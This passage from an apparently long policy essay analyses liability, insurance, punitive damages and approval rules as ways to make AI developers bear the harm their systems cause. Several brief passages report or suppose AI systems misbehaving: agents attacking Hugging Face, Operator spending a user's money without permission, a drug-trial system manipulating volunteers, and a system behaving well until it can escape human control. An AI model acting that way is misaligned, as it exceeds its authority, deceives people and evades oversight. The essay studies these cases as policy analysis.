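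Another objection is that nobody could spend so much usefully. The baseline budget is more than $4 trillion a year in the United States, and there may not be enough capable researchers to employ. The model also assumes AI will be developed, so it doesn't compare safety research with delay. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. But that cost came from reduced economic activity, which is more like slowing AI development than paying for research. Jones also doubts that 4% was the best amount.

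Even if the baseline is right, a developer has little financial reason to act on it. In Jones's model, the first dollar of safety spending reduces the expected loss by about $4, so a developer that bears less than about a quarter of the loss would spend nothing. In an extinction, Anthropic's owners would bear about 0.0014% of the loss.

### What the rule leaves out

Safety research can also prevent harm from other companies' systems. If a developer spends $50 million on a new way to detect dangerous behaviour and publishes it, the method might prevent $400 million of harm from its own system and $1.6 billion from its rivals'. If the developer bears 10% of the harm from its own system and none of the harm from its rivals', it saves $40 million, so it loses $10 million on research that prevents $2 billion of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives this spillover and high upfront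 costs as reasons to expect too little safety research. Each developer would also rather wait for another to pay for the research.

Safety work that improves the product has the opposite effect. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can both prevent accidents and win customers. If each dollar of safety work brings in 60 cents of extra profit, it needs to save the developer only 40 cents in harm to be worthwhile. In the worked example, a developer with a 10% share would then spend $400 million instead of $216 million, and the remaining harm would fall from $3.2 billion to $2 billion.

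Work that makes a model more capable can also make it more dangerous, so part of this gain may disappear. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power ("compute") between safety research, capability research and customers. The lab loses little by committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless the safety work also advances capability. Shifting compute from customers to safety early lowers the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% at full speed to 51%, or from an assumed 25% to 14%. In this model, customers can therefore bear some of the burden of safety through slower or scarcer service.

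A developer's leaders may care about victims even when the company doesn't bear the harm. If they treat a dollar of harm to others as a five-cent loss to themselves, the company behaves as if φ were five percentage points higher. This concern matters most when φ is low. In the worked example, it would raise the safety budget of a developer with a 1% share from zero to $145 million and cut the harm from $10 billion to $4.1 billion.

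Shareholders may object to such spending, but they can't always prevent it. Anthropic planned to give its seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the cover of its prospectus. It is harder to tell whether the founders will use that power to pay for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, and takes it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

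Leaders' beliefs about the risk matter as much as their values. A leader who thinks harm is half as likely as it is will spend on safety as if φ were half as large. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes overconfidence as common in young industries with many venture-backed start-ups. It also mentions the winner's curse. If ten companies estimate the danger of a new system, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release it, and its estimate is probably too low.

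Leaders also have their own lives at stake in a catastrophe, but their stake is tiny compared with everyone else's combined. If 100 leaders each valued their life at $1 billion, avoiding a 1% risk of extinction would be worth a total of $1 billion to them. For the world's population, at the regulators' value per life, it would be worth about $1 quadrillion, a million times as much.

A higher share can also leave a developer with less money for safety. In the worked example, a developer with a 10% share spends $216 million on safety and expects to lose another $316 million from the harm that remains, for a total of $532 million. At 20%, it would want to spend $347 million on safety, and its total cost would rise to $794 million. A start-up with $600 million could afford the total at 10% but not at 20%, where it would have to raise money or close. Tsoy notes that strict safety rules could also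 reduce profits enough to drive a provider out of the market.

Damages for past harm are worse for safety because new precautions can't reduce them. If the same start-up had to pay a $500 million judgment over last year's accidents, it would have only $100 million left for everything else.

### What developers spend on safety

The best recent figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research and development carried out by AI systems used about 12%.

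EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.3 billion. If half of that spending went to research and development, and the week in July was typical, safety work used roughly $270 million of compute in those six months, or 1.6% of revenue. If all of the spending went to research and development, the figure would be roughly $540 million. Neither amount includes salaries.

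Even the higher figure is about $1.1 billion a year, or 0.004% of American GDP. If thirty companies each spent that much, the total would be about 0.1% of GDP, a tenth of the 1% that Jones's model supports in most simulations.

Anthropic produced the 6% estimate itself. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. It also expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down together, which suggests that competition affects how it divides its compute now.

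In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If this applies to a training run that would otherwise cost $100 million, monitoring adds $20 million. The figure measures added computing, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI devotes 20% of its research to safety, or that it spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic does.

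Counts of people and papers are even rougher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that the industry's safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* counts publications, but warns that the count may be a poor measure of the effort labs put into safety research. A company may publish its safety research and keep its most valuable capability research secret, which would make safety look like a larger part of its work than it is.

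All these figures depend on what counts as safety. Testing whether a model would help someone make biological weapons clearly counts. Reducing invented answers is a less clear case, because it prevents harm but also helps sell subscriptions. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of capability research for rules that would limit the compute spent on it. The definition errs toward counting some harmless work as capability research, to keep companies from relabeling capability research as something else. It would therefore tend to give a lower figure for safety than a company's own definition.

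Outsiders would also need to check the records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose of every computing job and publish the totals. They think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than all the safety spending Anthropic reports.

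To estimate a developer's incentives, it helps to record both what it spends on reducing harm and how much profit it gives up by doing so. A $10 million accuracy project that brings in $9 million of extra profit costs the developer only $1 million, while a $10 million fraud filter that attracts no customers costs it the full amount. Without the second figure, a safety budget is weak evidence about φ. In the worked example, a developer that spends $400 million on safety might bear 25% of the harm, or it might bear 10% and earn back 60 cents of every dollar it spends.

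## Policies that make up for the missing share

Governments can make developers bear more of the harm they cause, but the right policy depends on why a developer's share is low. Larger damages give a rich company a reason to prevent fraud, but they add no incentive for a start-up that an accident would bankrupt anyway. Insurance can cover damages the start-up couldn't pay, but insurers don't pay victims who never make a claim.

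### When few victims claim

If a developer pays for only one injury in five, a court can restore its incentive to take care by charging it five times the harm in the cases it loses. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the general rule in a 1998 article on punitive damages:

damages = harm × (1 ÷ chance of having to pay)

Suppose a $3 million filter cuts expected harm from $20 million to $12 million, and the developer is strictly liable but has a 20% chance of paying for each injury.

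| | Ordinary damages | Five times the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages without the filter | $4 million | $20 million |
| Expected damages with the filter | $2.4 million | $12 million |
| Saving | $1.6 million | $8 million |

The developer installs the filter only if courts multiply the damages. Larger awards also attract lawyers, which could raise the chance that the developer has to pay. If that chance rose to 40%, the developer would expect to pay twice the harm, and the right multiplier would fall from 5 to 2.5. The multiplier should be smaller still for a developer that also loses customers after an accident.

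Multiplying damages to make up for victims who are never paid leads to enormous awards when claims are very rare. In Utah and Colorado, about one in eighty victims of medical negligence received a payment, so a $1 million injury would lead to an $80 million award. But hospitals' premiums came to about 10% of the cost of negligent injuries, so multiplying by ten would come closer to making up the missing share. Ten is also about the most that American courts can use, since the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages, which are added to compensation, will rarely be constitutional if they are more than nine times as large.

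Multiplied damages also make it more profitable to hide evidence. With a multiplier of five, concealing a $1 million injury saves $5 million. Courts could award only ordinary damages for injuries that the developer reports itself. This fits the formula, because a developer that reports an injury is much more likely to pay for it.

Even damages of ten times the harm won't lead people to sue over the smallest losses. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. A no-fault compensation scheme, which Haykel also discusses, could refund such losses without a lawsuit. However, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that paying for such a scheme with a flat levy, as the American oil spill fund does with its tax on each barrel, gives companies no reason to be careful. A levy based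 on each developer's own record of claims would give developers that reason.

### When carelessness is hard to prove

In negligence cases, courts rarely ask whether an activity was worth its danger to other people, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expects them to treat AI the same way. A developer that ran all the usual safety tests would probably escape liability if a criminal jailbroke its model and used it for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak.

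Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI like blasting with dynamite, and apply strict liability. Developers would then have a reason to consider precautions that no court would require, such as delaying a release. Factories provide some evidence that this kind of liability reduces harm. American states made employers responsible for workers' injuries in the 1910s, regardless of fault, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Machinery also improved in those years, so liability may explain only part of the decline.

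Strict liability suits some harms better than others. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, worry most about excessive lawsuits in fields like medicine, where injuries are common even with good care. A patient who gets worse after using a chatbot might have got worse anyway, whereas the cause of harm is clearer when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer. Weil and Arnold would also let developers, deployers and users divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no chance to negotiate.

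They oppose safe harbours, which protect a company from lawsuits if it meets certain requirements. Haykel describes the appeal of giving developers immunity in return for accepting audits and disclosing more about their systems. But a developer with immunity has little financial reason to do anything the auditors don't ask for. Under negligence law, developers can already present a good audit as evidence of reasonable care.

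One objection to making developers liable is that they would pay for crimes that users chose to commit. In 2005, Congress protected gun makers from most claims over crimes committed with their guns. Weil argues that AI is different because developers can build safeguards against misuse, whereas nobody knows how to make a gun that works for self-defence but not for murder. This is more convincing for voice cloning, where a developer can block requests to copy a particular person, than for finding software flaws, where a model that helps a security team can find the same flaws for a thief. Charging the developer only for the harm its model adds would answer part of the objection, and the developer could still sue the criminal to recover the money.

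### Benefits that developers don't capture

Full liability would make a developer pay for all the harm its product does, although the developer receives only part of the benefit. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators captured about 2.2% of the value of technological advances in the American economy between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

Suppose an AI research tool earns its developer $10 million, gives other people $90 million of benefits and does $30 million of harm. Society is $70 million better off with the tool. A developer that bears 10% of the harm still makes $7 million and continues to offer the tool, but one that bears all the harm loses $20 million and shuts the tool down.

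Weil replies that if the benefits outweigh the risks, developers should be willing to continue and their customers should be willing to pay higher prices. A post from the Institute for Law & AI likewise argues that developers and customers together capture most of the benefit of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. Nordhaus's figure is compatible with this because it covers only the innovators' share of the benefit. If the $90 million goes to paying customers, the developer can probably raise the $20 million it needs by charging them more.

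The reply fails when the benefits go to people who pay nothing, such as scientists who build on the tool's published discoveries. A subsidy of just over $20 million would then keep the tool running, and the developer would still save a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevented. Reducing the developer's liability would also keep the tool running but would weaken the incentive to prevent harm. However, a subsidy requires someone to measure the benefits, which may be as hard as measuring the harm.

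### Punitive damages for near misses

Some catastrophes would be too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm but could have caused such a catastrophe. Weil imagines a system that runs a drug trial and can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can afford to compensate them, but it would also owe punitive damages because the incident reveals that the system deceives people in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended.

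The size of the award depends on how often near misses occur. If there are 1,000 for every $2 trillion catastrophe, each award has to include $2 billion of extra damages. If there are only ten, each has to include $200 billion, which a start-up worth $6 billion couldn't pay. Weil accepts that the method fails when near misses are rare. A system that behaves well until it can escape human control may produce none at all. The method also can't cover extinction, because at the regulators' value per life, even a million near misses would each require about $107 billion of extra damages.

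Courts would struggle to set the extra damages. One expert might put the chance that the drug-trial system would have caused a $2 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in 100,000. The extra damages would be $2 billion on the first estimate and $20 million on the second. Either sum could be far more than nine times the volunteers' compensation. But in 1993 the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages more than 500 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did.

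### Compulsory insurance

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout compares two laws that would make AI companies buy liability insurance, and expects the broader one to achieve little.

| | Broad mandate | Trout's preferred mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophic risks |
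| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | None for dangers such as biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure |
| Insurer | Any, including the developer's own subsidiary | Independent and financially strong |

Insurance of $2 billion would do little to solve the problem of limited assets, because a developer worth $1.5 trillion could pay that much itself, and it is only 0.1% of a $2 trillion catastrophe. The main value of the insurance would be that an outside company, with its own money at risk, would have a reason to inspect the developer. A developer that insured itself through a subsidiary would not get this outside scrutiny.

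Insurers may be unwilling to cover harm from AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover to cost 6–10% of the limit each year, and the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could force insurance companies to offer the cover through a shared pool.

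At a premium of 10% of the cover, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. That is about 0.6% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026, but it could ruin a start-up. Trout suggests requiring less cover from smaller developers. However, smaller developers currently have an unfair advantage, because they can't lose more than they are worth. A start-up worth $6 billion with a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion accident expects to lose at most $60 million, while a large rival running the same risk can expect to lose $200 million. Requiring both to insure for the full amount would remove that advantage, so a cost that falls harder on small firms isn't always unfair to them.

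Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI safer, because insurers did little to make computer networks safer. Companies kept most cyberattacks secret, so insurers had poor data. Insurers failed to predict the surge in ransomware attacks in 2019 and 2020, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response. They mostly assessed customers by questionnaire and set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards the company had, in case the record helped someone sue. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide, than with chatbots and agents.

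Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. An AI insurer could also test a model by attacking it, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. Trout adds that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity. If a premium is 1% of revenue, a developer that doubles its sales pays twice as much. But a developer that halves its risk without changing its sales still pays the same premium, so Trout in effect concedes much of what Schwarcz and Wolff say about care.

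The two sides agree that companies should have to disclose more about incidents and safeguards. Trout would also make developers liable for catastrophes regardless of fault, so that they would gain less by hiding evidence of carelessness. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covered the whole industry might avoid funding safety research, because a new safeguard could raise the legal standard and expose its customers to more claims. Without liability, companies have little to insure, and Weil and Arnold point out that premiums stop reflecting the risk if courts don't make companies pay for the harm.

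A mandate would give insurers customers who can't refuse to buy. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also has links to AI safety organizations. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout wrote with Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, discloses that Dattani, a co-founder of the company, serves on the board of METR, which evaluates AI models, and that Kvist, the company's chief executive, serves on the board of the Center for AI Safety. These links don't make the argument wrong, but a government should be wary of letting the same people write the safety standards and sell the insurance.

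### Making other developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe, the rest of the industry should cover the shortfall. Nuclear operators already share some of the cost of each other's accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. Each AI developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

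Suppose a start-up worth $6 billion does $106 billion of harm, and three other developers have risk scores of 50, 30 and 20. The start-up pays $6 billion, and the others split the remaining $100 billion in proportion to their scores, paying $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion. Victims recover everything, whereas the start-up alone could have paid for less than 6% of the harm. The start-up's owners lose $6 billion either way, so the scheme doesn't directly make them more careful, but it gives their rivals a reason to share safety tools and put pressure on reckless companies.

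Friedman's main answer to moral hazard is that nobody else pays until the responsible developer has run out of money. He also considers exceptions to this rule, since bankruptcy might interrupt important safety work or put dangerous technology in worse hands. The formula for riskiness is a weaker part of the proposal, because if it used only computing power, model size and revenue, a developer that made its models twice as safe would owe just as much as before. Large developers might also use their new interest in a start-up's safety as an excuse to keep it out of the market, so the antitrust exemption Friedman suggests for genuine safety agreements would need strict limits.

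### Money posted before release

A larger potential disaster would normally make a developer more careful, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race in which it doesn't. Two developers compete for a prize worth V, and the winner takes all of it. Building the system costs I. It is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, each developer loses D, whoever released it. Each compares two outcomes:

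release first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

let the rival release first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice. If I is $10 billion, π is 90% and D is $100 billion, each developer will race for any prize above $11.1 billion. When the expected loss to both developers is counted, release is worthwhile only if the prize is above $33.3 billion.

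Tan proposes that developers post a deposit before releasing a system and forfeit it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. Tan's model requires a deposit of 2D, or $200 billion in this case, and Tan admits that no company could post twice the cost of global ruin. But in the model's equation, the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 10% chance. If the developer forfeits the deposit for any uncertified release, as Tan describes the policy, $20 billion is enough. Smaller deposits also help, much as bonds did with Texas oil producers.

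A developer might still forfeit the deposit if winning the race would bring enough power, so Tan also proposes sharing the prize. In the same example, guaranteeing the loser a third of the prize would raise the threshold for racing to $33.3 billion without any deposit.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds. Investors put up the collateral, the developer pays them a regular fee, and they can lose their money if a defined catastrophe occurs. This provides funds after a disaster, but the developer loses only what it pays in fees, so the fee has to reflect how safe the developer is to give it a reason to be careful. The investors' interests also differ from the victims'. Investors benefit from a narrow definition of catastrophe, and after a disaster they would have reason to argue that it didn't qualify.

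### Deciding before release

Liability can fail even when courts work perfectly, because a developer acts on its own estimate of the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models developers who are more optimistic than the rest of society and whose beliefs the regulator can't observe. Suppose a product would earn $100 million, and society expects it to do $150 million of harm while its developer expects $60 million. A developer that must pay for all the harm expects to make $40 million, so it releases the product, even though society expects to lose $50 million. In the model, capping damages at the product's revenue can also lead a developer to release a product that society expects to lose from, even when everyone agrees about the risk.

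Taxing the developer before release according to the expected harm doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the right tax depends on what the developer believes, and a developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. They propose two stages instead. The regulator first allows either a full release or a test on a limited number of users. After seeing the results, it approves a wider release or orders the product withdrawn. In the model, this produces the best outcome for society, even with limited liability.

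The result depends on the assumption that a single developer charges customers the full value of the product, which leaves out the benefits that Nordhaus found developers don't capture. The other assumptions are that harm to others grows with the number of users, that everyone sees the test results, and that the developer can withdraw the product completely. But a company can't withdraw an AI model that people have already downloaded. Tests can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had bought the models, so approval at release would come too late to prevent some accidents.

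The first version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) reached a different conclusion. In that model, the developer also chooses how novel its product will be, and approval alone fails because the developer still builds something too risky. Compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome if testing is cheap, even when the developer's liability is limited. The 2025 model takes the product as given and adds disagreement between the developer and the regulator about risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) keep the 2025 model's two-stage solution. Real developers choose what to build and disagree with regulators about the danger, so combining approval with liability is probably safer than using either alone.

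Approval also requires knowledge that regulators may not have. Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk in advance, and a regulator deciding whether to approve a model faces a similar difficulty. The regulator's task is slightly easier because it needs to know only whether the expected harm exceeds the benefit, not by how much.

### A policy for voice scams

In the hypothetical voice scam, 1,000 victims each lost $9,000, investigators traced only 15 cases to the developer's tool, and one victim won in court. Ten times the usual damages for that victim would be $90,000, or 1% of the total harm, so tracing has to improve before multiplied damages can make up for the missing share.

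Suppose a law requires voice tools to mark their output, and the marks let investigators identify the tool in 150 cases. A regulator charges the developer for each one, so victims don't need lawyers. At $9,000 a case, the developer pays $1.35 million, or 15% of the $9 million in harm. Multiplying the charge by about 6.7 would make the developer pay for all of it. If fraudsters would have stolen 40% of the money without the tool, the developer should pay only $5.4 million, which requires a multiplier of four, or $36,000 per case.

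Suppose a $1 million filter would halve the fraud. At the central estimate, the developer bears 0.8% of the harm, or $72,000, so the filter would save it $36,000. Under the new policy, the filter would save it $2.7 million, so the developer would install it. The charges for the remaining fraud would also raise $2.7 million, enough to repay 300 of the 500 remaining victims in full, including many whose cases nobody could trace. The policy would fail against fraudsters who run a downloaded model and remove the mark, and honest developers shouldn't have to pay for those cases.

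### A policy for a $2 trillion catastrophe

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. A programme of testing and containment would cost $700 million a year and halve that chance, preventing $1 billion of expected harm a year. There are also 100 near misses for every catastrophe, and the programme would halve those too. The table shows how much the programme would save a developer each year under different policies.

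| Policy | Developer worth $1.5 trillion | Start-up worth $6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Current law, at the central estimate | $300 million | $1.2 million |
| Strict liability that courts always enforce | $750 million | $3 million |
| The same, plus $2 billion of insurance priced by risk | $751 million | $4 million |
| Strict liability plus damages for near misses | $1 billion | About $300 million |

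The large developer pays $5 billion for each near miss, which makes up for the $500 billion it couldn't pay after a catastrophe. The start-up would owe about $20 billion and would go bankrupt at the first near miss. That prospect gives it far more reason to be careful than a catastrophe does, but not enough reason to pay for the programme.

Strict liability is therefore barely enough to make the large developer pay for the programme, and no form of liability is enough to make the start-up do so. A regulator that made the programme a condition of release would get both to pay for it. If the start-up couldn't afford $700 million a year, it would have to build something less dangerous or find a richer partner.

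The case for requiring the programme depends on the 1 in 1,000 estimate. If the chance is about 7 in 10,000, the programme costs as much as the harm it prevents. If it is 1 in 100,000, the programme prevents only $10 million of harm a year, and the requirement wastes $690 million. A regulator that can't tell which estimate is right could first allow a small, closely watched release, then require the full programme before a wider one unless the results show that the danger is much lower.
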